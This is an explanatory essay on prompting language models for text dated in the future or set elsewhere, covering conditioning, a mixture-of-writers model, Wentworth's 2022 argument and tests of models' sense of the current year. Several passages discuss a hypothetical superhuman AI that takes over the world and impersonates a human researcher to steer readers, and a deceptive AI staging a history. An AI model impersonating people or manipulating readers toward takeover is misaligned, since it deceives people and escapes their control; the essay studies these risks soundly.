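# Asking language models for text from the future or another setting: what people there would write and what today's writers imagine

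## What it means to ask a model for text from another time or setting

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, so it can continue any text a user supplies. This text, called the prompt, does not have to come from a real document. In 2026, for example, a user can type the heading of a post on an AI research forum, with a researcher's name and the date 14 March 2050, and the model will write the post.

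The model might return something close to what that researcher would really write in 2050, with 24 more years of work to draw on. This is *actual text*, meaning what people in the requested context did write or would write. The model might instead return *imagined text*, which is what somebody in 2026 would write if they pictured a post from 2050, with today's ideas and worries under a later date. Both carry the same heading and may read well, but the user could learn something that nobody has worked out yet only from actual text. AI safety researchers argued in 2022 over whether a prompt like this one could ever produce actual text. Historians and social scientists face the same doubt when they ask a model to answer as a Victorian would, or as a member of a group they don't belong to.

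### From training text to continuation

Developers start with a large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is one bit if that probability was one half, and ten bits if it was 1 in 1,024. Over trillions of tokens, the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. This stage is called pre-training, and a model that has gone through it and no later stage is usually called a *base model*. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate such models, uses the term in that sense.

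The penalty depends only on how well the model's text matches the documents. If horoscopes in the data promise romance, a model that continues a horoscope with accurate astronomy is penalized more than one that promises romance.

So it matters which documents went in. The *training distribution* is the population of documents from which the training text came. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares it to the view through a camera. The camera is the chain from events in the world, to what people put on the internet, to what a developer's software collects and keeps. No text enters after a date called the *training cutoff*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives the cutoff as June 2026. The chain no longer carries only human writing. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University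 of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a family of models whose pre-training text includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that other software wrote or rewrote.

A prompt works on this distribution by *conditioning*, which means restricting a probability distribution to the cases that match something given. Here, the matching cases are documents that the training distribution might yield and that begin with the prompt, and conditioning gives the probabilities of their possible continuations. To generate text, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats.

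The assistants that most people use have had further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that the software places the user's message inside a dialogue and has the model continue the assistant's side. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that those continuations are helpful and accurate. On the paper's account, the result is still a predictive model, but one that reliably produces a particular character. This complicates a request for a post from 2050, because the model is continuing a transcript in which an assistant makes up a post on request, and the post is therefore imagined text. Base models largely avoid this complication, although the distinction between them and assistants is less sharp than it was. The K2 Team includes records of AI agents at work in mid-training, a stage before post-training that continues next-token prediction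 on more carefully chosen text.

### The mixture of possible writers

A document's *writing context* is who actually wrote it, when and in what circumstances, even if the document says otherwise. A model trained only on text never observes this context directly. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) formalize a related point about the meaning a speaker intends. For someone who has only the words, the uncertainty about that meaning equals the uncertainty that would remain for a listener who knew the context, plus the uncertainty that the context would remove. More text of the same kind cannot remove the second part.

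The best a model can do, then, is spread its bets over the contexts that could have produced the words so far. In symbols:

P(text | prompt) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | prompt) × P(text | c, prompt)

Here c is a writing context, and the sum runs over all such contexts. Each term is the probability that a document with this opening came from c, multiplied by the probability that a writer in c would continue with this text. The formula is the law of total probability applied to the training distribution. It is an idealisation of a real model, since no model fits its training distribution perfectly.

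Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, wrote down the formula to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their c is a "latent concept", a hidden variable that governs how a document unfolds. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) allows c to be any hidden information that helps with the prediction, which can include the writing context. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) still relies on this reading to interpret a model's next-token probabilities.

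Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an imagined encyclopedia written by a committee. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. If an article opens with a claim found only in the first set, its author cannot be someone who believes only the second. If it goes on to make only first-set claims, its author is also less likely to be someone who believes both. A model has to track these clues about the author to predict the articles well. The same narrowing happens with text the model generates, because each new token becomes part of the text to be continued. If a "post from 2050" happens to open with a stock phrase from science fiction, the rest of it will probably be science fiction.

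*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, supplied the vocabulary that many people use for this picture. It describes the model as a *simulator*, a general rule for continuing a text, and the writers and characters in its output as *simulacra*. The rule governs simulacra roughly as the laws of physics govern physical objects. On this view, a simulated writer may not know something that the model could predict correctly under another prompt. Conjecture concedes that a couple of pages of text leave most of the writing situation unspecified, and that nobody yet knows how a powerful simulator would treat a prompt that is *out of distribution*, unlike anything its training distribution would be expected to yield. Hubinger and colleagues add that the model needs more than a picture of the author, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings.

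### Why a label fits two kinds of writer

The problem is in the first factor, P(c | prompt). By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(c) × P(prompt | c), which is how common the context is in the training data times how often documents from that context open in this way. People may seldom use the labels that describe them, which would make the second term small. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues this for social groups. Text on the web rarely comes with its author's identity. Text that does name an identity is often about the group, and an outsider is at least as likely as a member to have written it. The same problem applies to historical periods. A woman writing to her sister in 1876 had little reason to call the letter Victorian, but a modern novelist or a teacher setting an exercise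 has good reason to.

A small example shows how far this can go. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a collection holds 12,000 letters of this general kind:

| | Letters that people wrote in the 1870s | Later imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the collection | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Number that open with the words "A letter by a Victorian" | 10 | 1,000 |
| Number that open with a town, a date in 1876 and "My dear sister" | 2,000 | 200 |
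| Chance that the next paragraph dwells on propriety | 2% | 40% |

Real letters outnumber imitations five to one. But if the prompt is "A letter by a Victorian", 1,000 of the 1,010 matching documents are imitations, so imitations get 99 per cent of the weight. The chance of a paragraph on propriety is then 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 40%, or about 40 per cent. If the prompt is instead the town, the date and the greeting, 2,000 of the 2,200 matching documents are real letters, so real letters get 91 per cent of the weight. The chance then drops to about 5.5 per cent, although the model and its knowledge of the 1870s are the same.

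More detail in the prompt often helps, and Xie and colleagues' analysis shows when. In their setting, the weight on a wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, provided that the pre-training distribution contains the right concept and that the concepts differ enough in how probable they make the prompt. A skilled forger who gets every period detail right is therefore hard to rule out by adding more period details.

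The post from 2050 appears to fail that second condition. In a table like the one above, the entry for posts that people wrote in 2050 would be zero, however the prompt was worded. But a model does more than count. Its training data includes forum posts from many different years, so it might learn how posts change over time and extend the trend to 2050. Or it might treat a future date as a sign that the text is fiction. The formula doesn't determine which of these would happen, because it doesn't specify what a model does with contexts that never appeared in its data.

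A user also cannot solve the problem by declaring the text genuine. A prompt imposes what Hubinger and colleagues call an *observation conditional*, which fixes what the document looks like but leaves the facts behind it to be inferred. An article can have "New York Times" at the top even if the newspaper never published it, and even a date in a separate data field could be wrong or forged.

### Three gaps, and whether there is anything to compare with

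Some requests ask a model for text from a later time. Nobody in 2026 can check a model's version of a post from 2050, but researchers can test shorter gaps. They can ask a model with a cutoff of June 2026 for text from that autumn and compare it with what people actually wrote then. They can also take a model with a much older cutoff and compare its output with text from the years since. A good result over six months is weak evidence that a model would do well over 24 years.

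Other requests stay within the period that the training data cover but move to a different setting. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives the example of what a Quaker periodical in the United States could have said in the 1860s about the treatment of Native Americans. Requests for 'a Victorian' also belong here, since the data reach back that far. Actual text exists for all of these, perhaps in an archive, and where the people concerned are alive, a researcher can ask them the same question. However, the training data may include the very passage used for comparison, so a good match could be due to memorization alone.

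A user can also ask for text from a world that never existed, such as the papers of a researcher who has spent thirty years in a calm and well-funded institute while the rest of AI development stood still. No such papers exist or ever will. "What the researcher would write" is therefore a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would follow if the world were different in some respect, whereas a prompt only selects among documents from the world as it is. Milder versions of this problem occur in ordinary use. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) observe in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that there is no authentic conversation between a twenty-first-century questioner and somebody from 1914, so a chatbot that plays a person from 1914 has no original to match. A reader can still judge whether such text is consistent and plausible, but good fiction is also consistent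 and plausible.

### Two ways of testing

Where actual text does exist, researchers can put it to use in two ways, and the *Chronologic* team use both.

In the first method, the researcher gives the model the prompt together with a real passage, and measures the probability the model assigns to that passage instead of having it write one. A common unit is *bits per byte*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability divided by the length of the passage in bytes. A lower figure means the model predicted the passage better. Underwood and colleagues compare the probability of the real answer with those of distractors, which are answers that are factually wrong or in the style of the wrong period. The method needs no judge, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. The figures are also hard to interpret for models that reason at length before they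 answer.

In the second, the model writes freely and somebody compares the result with real text. This is closer to what users care about, but it is harder to score because a question put to, say, a liberal British politician of the 1840s has many good answers. Underwood and colleagues therefore treat each historical passage as one sample from a larger population, and for some questions they collect several real answers to see how widely those vary. Finding a judge is also difficult because nobody alive today grew up reading and writing the prose of 1840.

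The two methods can disagree about the same model, as the mixture formula shows. In the earlier example, "A letter by a Victorian", real letter-writers had 1 per cent of the weight. The probability of a real letter under the whole mixture is therefore at least one hundredth of its probability under the real letter-writers alone. This adds at most log<sub>2</sub> 100 bits, which is less than seven, to the score of the entire letter. For a letter of 2,000 bytes, that is about 0.003 bits per byte, a difference that would be easy to miss. Yet 99 of every 100 letters that this model writes would be imitations. A good score on real text therefore shows that the model can represent the people in question, but we can only find out how often it will write as they did, under a given prompt, by looking at its own output.

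## A researcher's post from 2050: the argument of 2022

The request for a post from 2050 comes from *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close*, an essay John Wentworth published on an online forum in 2022. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He was examining the idea that, if a language model can imitate researchers, somebody could take a shortcut by prompting it for the alignment research of the coming decades and reading the results now. In his example, someone asks GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, for a post by Wentworth himself from 2050.

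Wentworth thinks the plan has merits. Imitated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have, and a computer could run them faster than real time. Imitating people is also simple to train for, and a faithful imitation should be about as trustworthy as the person it copies. He assumes that training succeeds, so that the model predicts text and has no hidden aims. But he argues that even then, the plan helps only if humanity is already close to solving alignment.

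The trouble starts because predicting what will appear under a researcher's name is different from simulating the researcher. Ideally, a computer would run a detailed copy of the researcher's mind in a stable, research-friendly environment for as long as the work took. A text predictor instead estimates what a document from 2050 will look like, given where the actual world is heading.

### The window between too little and too much generalisation

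A post from 2050 is worth requesting only if it contains something that nobody knows yet. Wentworth concedes that he might spend decades repeating himself, as some researchers do, in which case a model could easily predict his 2050 post but the post would not be worth requesting. A useful post has to go beyond everything in the training data, so the model must generalise far out of distribution. If it generalises too little, it will produce a post that could have been written in 2022.

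Some commenters thought this asked for more than anyone needed. A model could instead imitate today's researchers, quickly generating ideas, criticising them, and passing the promising ones on to people. Thousands of these imitations could run in parallel, and all would stay close to the training data. The plan is sensible, but it replaces the request for a post from 2050 with a different one. It would work well if progress depends on trying many ideas, but less well if progress requires thirty years of discoveries that each build on the one before.

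A model that generalises very well creates a different problem. Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is on course to take over the world before 2050, and the model can infer this from its training data. The best prediction of a document with Wentworth's name and a 2050 date may then be text that a superhuman AI would write that year while posing as him. He expects such a text to influence its readers in ways that help bring about the takeover.

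So the plan works only if the model generalises well enough to find new ideas but not so well that it predicts the AI's writing. Nobody knows how wide this range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

Cohen and Hutter reach a much more reassuring conclusion about imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. Their argument covers a learner whose target is human behaviour. Wentworth's worry is that the target may not be human behaviour, because a name and a date at the top of a post do not guarantee a human author. A perfect predictor of posts from 2050 could therefore be dangerous even if a perfect imitator of Wentworth would be safe.

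Wentworth's argument also depends on an unstated assumption that an AI in control of the world would publish posts in his name. Prompting for a post favours futures in which somebody writes one. The table below shows how much this matters, using invented numbers, including an even chance that a genuine post exists if people keep control until 2050.

| Chance that an AI in control publishes a fake post | Share of matching posts that are fake, if people keep control in 1 future out of 32 | The same share, if people keep control in 1 future out of a million |
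|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | more than 99.99% |
| 1% | 38% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.5% |

If people have a reasonable chance of keeping control and fakes are rare, most matching posts are genuine. If that chance is one in a million, even very rare fakes outnumber the genuine ones. This supports Wentworth's point that the plan becomes safer as the outlook improves. He therefore recommends near dates, which leave less time for a takeover, and in 2022 he considered a prompt for 2025 safer than one for 2050.

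One commenter proposed keeping the date in the present. The simulated researcher would wake up repeatedly at the same moment, with no memory of the earlier rounds but with a written record of their results. Decades of work could build up while the outside world stayed the same. A takeover could still happen during the short simulated period, but this is less likely, and the model might know enough about the present to rule it out. The operators could also ask the real researcher some of the questions and compare the answers, which nobody can do for 2050. The proposal's weakness is that the written record makes the prompt stranger with every round, since no researcher has ever woken up to thirty years of their own forgotten notes.

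Another commenter raised a problem of circularity. A model that people consult about the future will help to shape that future, so a correct prediction has to account for its own effects. Such a self-consistent prediction is called a fixed point. The commenter gave the example of a model that doubles humanity's chance of success, and said that success is then the only fixed point. On a simple reading, failure is one too. If the model predicts a chance *p* and its help raises the chance to 2*p*, up to a maximum of 1, then *p* = 1 and *p* = 0 are both self-consistent. When there are several fixed points, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model predicts. Wentworth replied that he had left this problem out on purpose because it is complicated and affects many other schemes too. Arun Jose, who writes as Jozdien, discusses it in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022).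 Preliminary tests with GPT-3, a model from 2020, suggested that it didn't work out a self-consistent prediction and simply drew on how people usually react to GPT-3's output.

### Learning a fact and changing it

Simulated researchers in a safe environment would avoid the problem of the AI author, because no AI takes over in their world. Wentworth argues that putting the safe environment into the prompt would not work, because a prompt conditions the model's predictions and this request needs a counterfactual.

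Umbrellas show the difference. Suppose that it rains on 30 days out of 100 in some town. People carry umbrellas on 29 of the rainy days and forget them on the other one, and nobody carries an umbrella on a dry day. A visitor hears that nobody has an umbrella today. There are 71 days like this, and it rains on only one of them, so the chance that people will get wet is low:

P(wet | no umbrellas) = 1/71, or about 1.4 per cent

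Now suppose that the mayor confiscates all the umbrellas at dawn, whatever the weather. It rains as often as before, so:

P(wet | do(no umbrellas)) = 30 per cent

The *do* marks an *intervention*, meaning that somebody sets the fact from outside, so it is no longer evidence of its usual causes. Although the visitor could infer dry weather from the missing umbrellas, the mayor can't make the weather dry by taking umbrellas away.

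A counterfactual also keeps what actually happened, except for what it changes. If it rained yesterday and people stayed dry under their umbrellas, then without umbrellas they would have got wet, because it would still have rained. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) stresses that this kind of question differs from asking what an intervention does in general. Wentworth's request resembles the question about yesterday. He wants to keep the actual researchers and state of knowledge, remove the takeover, and see what the researchers write.

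Conditioning on "no AI takeover before 2050" works like the visitor's inference. It favours whatever would best explain the absence of a takeover, which might be a war that destroyed the chip factories. A prompt can't even guarantee that no takeover happened, since it fixes only what a document says.

Sequence models can make the same mistake about their own output. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates this with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from the games of an expert who knows where the prize is and opens that box. The model then plays without this knowledge and picks a box more or less at random. Because the expert's choice revealed where the prize was, the model treats its own guess as evidence that the prize is there. It uses p(θ | a, o), where θ is the location of the prize, a is the choice and o is what the player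 observes, but it should use p(θ | do(a), o), in which the choice carries no information about the location. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors delusions and trace them to hidden factors that confuse cause and effect, without which conditioning does no harm.

When a user asks for text from another time or setting, the writing context is hidden from the model, which has to infer it from the prompt. The user means "after thirty years in a calm institute" as an instruction, but a base model treats the phrase as a clue to who writes such phrases. A prompt that left no doubt about the context would remove this problem, so it remains possible that better prompts are enough, provided that the model can represent the right context.

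Wentworth concludes that a counterfactual query would require changing the model's internals. He mentions early work that did this with some success, but he didn't consider it robust enough to rely on, and nobody had used it for anything as complicated as a world without an AI takeover. Later work on counterfactuals in language models addresses a narrower question. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) examines what a model would have written if part of its input had been different and its random draws had been the same. Ordinary generation can't show this, so the method adds a causal model of the random draws. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers doing this kind of work may intervene on either the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, or the tokens in the prompt. Changing a prompt is therefore an intervention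 on the model, but Wentworth needs an intervention on the world that the text describes, which changing a prompt doesn't provide. Editing the model's internals doesn't automatically provide it either, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation* reports that common editing methods have considerable side effects.

### How many bits an imitation can supply

Wentworth measures "close" in bits, the unit of the training penalty. Each bit halves the probability. Suppose a future model, which he calls GPT-12, assigns a 1-in-32 chance to humanity surviving AGI. Since 32 is 2<sup>5</sup>, humanity needs five bits of what he calls *optimization pressure*, a push towards outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. If the chance is about one in a million, it needs 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. He claims that a model imitating researchers can safely supply only a few bits.

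One commenter objected that nobody could justify being so certain of doom. Wentworth replied that readers' uncertainty doesn't matter, because the model's own estimate determines which future it writes from. He added that a model that generalises well enough to do new research can probably also predict with confidence whether AGI will take over. That would be good news if the model predicted that people would keep control.

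Even if somebody manages to restrict the model to futures without a takeover, the text will come from the most probable of these, and when survival is unlikely, they may have little to do with calm research. Wentworth's examples are nuclear war, an asteroid, aliens who step in to stop humanity's AI, and time travel. Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophes that prevent a takeover have a total chance of one in a million. If peaceful success has a chance of 1 in 32, it is 31,250 times more likely than the catastrophes, and the restriction gives the user roughly what they wanted. If peaceful success has a chance of only 1 in 100 million, the catastrophes are 100 times more likely, and the restriction mostly selects ruined worlds.

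A user could exclude the ruined worlds by adding that people still publish blog posts, but then the next strangest explanation would become the most likely. Wentworth thinks a request needing many bits would have to specify the desired world in low-level detail.

He also calls the number of bits a direct measure of how far out of distribution the model has to go. A commenter showed that this can't be right in general, because an improbable prompt isn't always a strange one. For example, a prompt might list whether it rained or was sunny on each of twenty days in August. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, any such list has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits, the same as in Wentworth's gloomy case. But most of these lists look ordinary, so a model can continue one without going far beyond its training data.

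The commenter wanted to use the gap. For example, a prompt could specify weather that is plausible in each place but changes voter turnout in a few key districts, so that politicians who favour very strict AI regulation win. The world in the prompt would then be safer through ordinary luck. The commenter also saw the risk that a model might find the pattern suspicious and infer that an AI had been controlling the weather. The added conditions help only if they reduce the probability of a hostile AI faster than they reduce the probability of the world as a whole.

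Another example from the thread shows how quickly a small suspicion can become the likelier explanation. You enter a room and find ten coins on a table, all showing heads. Chance would produce this once in 1,024 times, but somebody may have arranged them. If you thought beforehand that there was a 1 per cent chance that somebody would arrange them, you should now consider it about ten times as likely as luck. The prompt about elections is safer than the coins only to the extent that its weather looks unchosen. It is hard to judge in advance whether a list of weather chosen for its effect on an election would look unchosen to a very capable model.

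### Whether fiction already contains other worlds

In the thread's sharpest exchange, a commenter asked for evidence that prompts cannot elicit text from counterfactual worlds. The commenter pointed out that fiction is set in such worlds, and that historical and mistaken texts also describe something other than the present world as it is. Prompting was clumsy in 2022, the commenter argued, but should improve with larger models and better techniques. The commenter also asked why, if a post from 2050 is an acceptable request, one shouldn't request a post by somebody who has spent thirty years in a stable, research-friendly environment.

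Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all that fiction, so it is imagined text. They don't know what somebody in a safer world would write in 2050, which is the whole reason for asking a model.

His reply works well for novels, but the objector's other examples are different. The people who wrote historical texts did live in our world, but with different institutions and knowledge. Their letters and papers are actual text from those conditions, and a model can learn from them how circumstances change what people write. Mistaken texts help less. A treatise that assumes a false theory shows how its author reasoned from it, but not what people would have discovered in a world where the theory was true.

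The objector accepted the distinction and restated it as whether a model takes the heading to begin a science fiction story or a serious research post. A user can't set this interpretation directly, but the objector thought enough prompting would bring the model close to the serious reading, for the stable institute as well as for the date.

Wentworth agreed about the date, at least in principle, since GPT could plausibly extend the trend in forum posts from earlier years, but he disagreed about the safer world. Every document in the training data comes from our world, so there is "exactly zero variation" from which a model could learn how people write in a world that AGI isn't about to take over. No prompt can fix this, he argued, because whatever the opening, the training distribution makes it unlikely that a writer from a different world would continue it.

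He then allowed one exception, a prompt containing a computer program that simulates researchers in a safe environment. Presumably this would work because a program's code determines its output in any world, so the correct continuation is what the simulated researchers write. But anyone who could write such a prompt would already know how to simulate researchers and wouldn't need the language model.

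### What the lack of variation rules out

The central point of the "no variation" argument is sound. Let *w* stand for the kind of world a document comes from, with *w* = 0 for ours and *w* = 1 for the safer one. All the training data has *w* = 0. Two models could agree on every training document, and so receive the same training penalty, yet give completely different answers for *w* = 1, so the data alone cannot establish what people in the safer world would write.

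The data contains no posts from 2050 either, but Wentworth accepts that date because earlier dates vary and may reveal a trend. So the absence of examples can't be decisive by itself. The argument depends on whether a safer world consists of parts that do vary in the data.

Many parts of the imagined setting are already known. Some scholars worked for decades in quiet institutes with secure funding, and others worked under pressure from rivals and deadlines. Governments have restricted some technologies and left others alone. People often combine known parts to predict something new. A doctor who has treated many patients with diabetes and many with broken hips can predict a good deal about the first patient who has both. Wentworth's argument doesn't show that a language model couldn't do the same.

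Such a combination is still a guess. Suppose that researchers five years into their careers cite 20 earlier results per paper at a busy company and 30 at a quiet institute, while researchers with thirty years' experience cite 40 at the company. The data include no researchers with thirty years' experience at the institute. They would cite 50 if the institute adds ten citations, or 60 if it multiplies citations by one and a half. Both rules fit the known cases exactly. Which answer a model gives depends on the kinds of pattern that its design and training favour, and more data of the same kind won't decide between them.

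Theorists of neural networks run into this problem in much simpler settings. *From SLT to AIT* gives the example of a model that learns to classify photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, usually assumes that all the data comes from a single distribution. This makes it hard to use the theory to predict whether the model will succeed indoors, but it doesn't mean that the model will fail.

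It is also odd to treat the absence of a takeover as the missing ingredient, because everyone who wrote the human text in the training data lived in a world that AI had not taken over. A model that continued the trend in forum posts from 2010 to 2022 would, without any special instruction, describe a 2050 in which people were still in charge. The safer world is missing only for a model that can predict a takeover and has to disregard that prediction. So the argument applies fully only at the edge of Wentworth's window where models begin to generalise too well. Weaker models are more likely to fail by producing nothing new.

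Even a model that could work out the missing combination might not use it, because people in our world write openings like "after thirty years in a calm institute" when they are inventing a character. The objection about combining parts doesn't answer this part of Wentworth's reply, because it assumes the model will treat the description as true, and a base model has no general reason to do so.

A model might combine known facts about institutes and careers to show how a contented, experienced researcher chooses topics and organises a paper. But it couldn't derive the paper's central result, a proof that nobody has found, from those facts. To write the paper, the model would have to find the proof, and a model that could do this might do it just as well if the prompt gave today's date.

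### The other proposals of 2022

Wentworth was criticising a plan that several people were developing that year. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn imagines a model with two inputs, the beginning of a text and a set of observations that the model treats as facts. In one scenario, the observations are that humanity banned research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, devoted 2 per cent of its income to alignment, and produced a verified textbook in the year 4000. The model then writes out the textbook. Treating the observations as facts would remove the doubt about whether the opening is fiction, but this is still conditioning, and a commenter worried that the most likely explanation for such an odd history was that a deceptive AI had staged it. Jermyn saw no reason for a model with so much data about the real world to prefer that explanation. In a follow-up that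 July, Jermyn dropped the altered past. A model asked for a world without the industrial revolution might still include aeroplanes, because they are common in the training data. The revised plan asks for research from about five years ahead, and for what researchers at that date wish they had worked on. Jose used ordinary prompts, such as an introduction to the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes, and expected a strong model to work out how society would have changed by then. A commenter objected that this treated a prompt as if it could set the model's internal picture of the world.

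Johannes Treutlein, also writing in July 2022, was more cautious. Treutlein noted that if the date 2030 is only part of the prompt, nothing distinguishes a text from 2030 from one by somebody in the present pretending to write then. Very unlikely conditions also magnify a model's errors, because they leave so little probability that a small mistake can change the whole answer. Treutlein therefore preferred prompts close to the training data, with people using the model's output to do better research and then training the model on the results. A commenter told Treutlein not to expect an alignment textbook from a century ahead, since the training data already includes text by people pretending to be from the future. Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text would probably not produce one. In 2023, Jermyn and Treutlein developed these ideas with Hubinger and colleagues.

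## Text dated after the training data ends: forecast or present-day fiction

Hubinger and colleagues' best guess in 2023 was that the models of the time, if asked for a post from 2050, would write what someone in the present might put under such a heading, though they too saw the appeal of asking.

### A camera that stops recording

Their comparison of training data to the view through a camera comes from Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A model learns to predict what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief is going to steal the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, the correct prediction is a picture of a diamond. The model may have predicted the theft, but a user who sees only the predicted picture won't learn about it.

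To predict the pictures well, the model has to represent both the vault and the camera. A language model likewise has to represent both the world and how its data was collected. The vault camera delivers its pictures in chronological order, but a language model is usually trained on documents in no particular order, so an article from 2024 can come before one from 2009. The language model therefore also has to estimate when each document was collected.

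The training data doesn't determine what a date after the cutoff means, because two different collection processes would have produced the same data. If collection stopped for good in June 2026, say, a page dated 2050 must have been written before then, perhaps by a novelist or someone who mistyped the year. If collection continues and the existing data is only the early part, a page dated 2050 could be genuine, and the model would have to predict what people will be writing by then.

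Hubinger and colleagues saw some reason for a model to learn that its data could include text from after the training cutoff. Training data covers many different years, so a few more would not be surprising, and developers sometimes take a model trained on text up to 2021 and train it further on text from 2022. But a model that has never seen later text may assign a higher probability to somebody writing a surprising document now than to a document from the future getting into its data. It would then describe what they call a counterfactual present, meaning today's world with whatever changes the prompt requires.

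### How present-day authors outweigh a good forecast

The result of the mixture formula depends heavily on which camera the model has learned. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we give a model with a cutoff of June 2026 the heading of a local newspaper report dated 3 March 2031. The training distribution contains 520 documents with headings like this, all written before the cutoff. Most are stories and school exercises, and a few are ordinary reports with a mistyped year. If the collection continued through 2031, it would also contain 10,000 genuine reports.

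Suppose too that the model is a good forecaster. It gives a 60 per cent chance that a genuine report from that day mentions falling school enrolment, a dull trend already visible in the birth figures. Authors who imagine 2031 mention it only 5 per cent of the time.

| Chance the model gives to the collection running through 2031 | Expected number of genuine reports | Genuine share of matching documents | Chance that the model's report mentions falling enrolment |
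|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 100 | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 66% | 41% |

The forecast is 60 per cent in every row, but in the first two rows, a reader of the model's report would conclude that the model had learned nothing about the trend. Training it on more information about birth rates would hardly help, because that would improve its predictions about 2031 without making it more likely to write as someone in 2031 would.

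A date just after the cutoff should cause less trouble, because few people write fiction set next month and a model can't determine exactly when its training data ends.

Hubinger and colleagues saw both a benefit and a drawback in having the model write from the present. It keeps the model from writing as the hostile AI author that worried Wentworth, but it also limits users to documents that someone could plausibly write now. A request for something very unlikely, such as a complete solution to alignment, can still lead the model to a strange explanation for the text. They add that the model might instead use the milder explanation that alignment research happens to be further along in the present, which would limit how strange its predictions became.

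### The informal tests on GPT-3.5

The paper's evidence is a few trials with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which were current in 2022 and had already received some training to follow instructions. These models tended to write from the standpoint of their own time even when the prompt told them not to. For example, they used "today" to mean the actual present, not the future date in the prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues also showed one of the models excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated the period. We would expect this from a model that treats future-dated text as fiction.

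But the pattern was irregular. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report on the Democrats' success in the midterm elections when it was dated to odd-numbered years, when the United States holds no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. The model wasn't checking dates carefully, so the difference between 2050 and 2100 may be noise. The paper gives no counts and draws its conclusion only tentatively. Judging an excerpt is also a different task from writing one, and a model could do the two in different ways.

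They also withdrew an example that used a future date. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. An earlier version of the paper had added a future date to the title to get a better attempt, but after more tests the authors were no longer convinced that the date had any real effect. They replaced it with "ARC Technical Report", which refers to an alignment research group. With that label, the model's text claimed to present a full solution but only outlined what the report would cover. The authors could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

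### Models that can state the date but don't write from it

In August 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more careful test, which used verb tense to find out which year a model treats as the present. An English writer today would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers tried many years and noted the first one at which present and future forms became more probable than past forms. Across 13 base models, that year differed from the training cutoff by an average of only ten months, so a base model's use of tense reflects fairly accurately where its data ends.

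They then told instruction-trained models that the current year was some other year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small model that had learned to read such a notice reported the stated year correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tense shifted to match in only 1.7 per cent of cases. When told that the year was 2223, it gave 2223 as the current year but still switched from "was" to "will" at about 2023.

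Larger models did better, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B repeated the stated year every time and used a tense that fit it for 53.3 per cent of the years, the best result of the models tested. Qwen3.5-9B also repeated the year every time but used a fitting tense for only 1.1 per cent. In the Gemma-3 family, a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

This supports the earlier observation about "today". A person in 2058 would write about 2045 in the past tense, but most of these models would write as if it were still in the future. The test is narrow because it checks a single verb after a phrase with no other context, and a long document full of details from 2058 would give a model many more clues to the date. Still, it shows that a model can state a date without writing from the perspective of someone living then.

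Further training did not fix this. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every year in the instruction data by a fixed amount, and the models gave the shifted year when asked. The year implied by their verb tenses was within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, but for 2223 it reverted to 2022. Editing the models' weights directly brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets, but the edited models still gave the year as 2022 or 2023 when asked.

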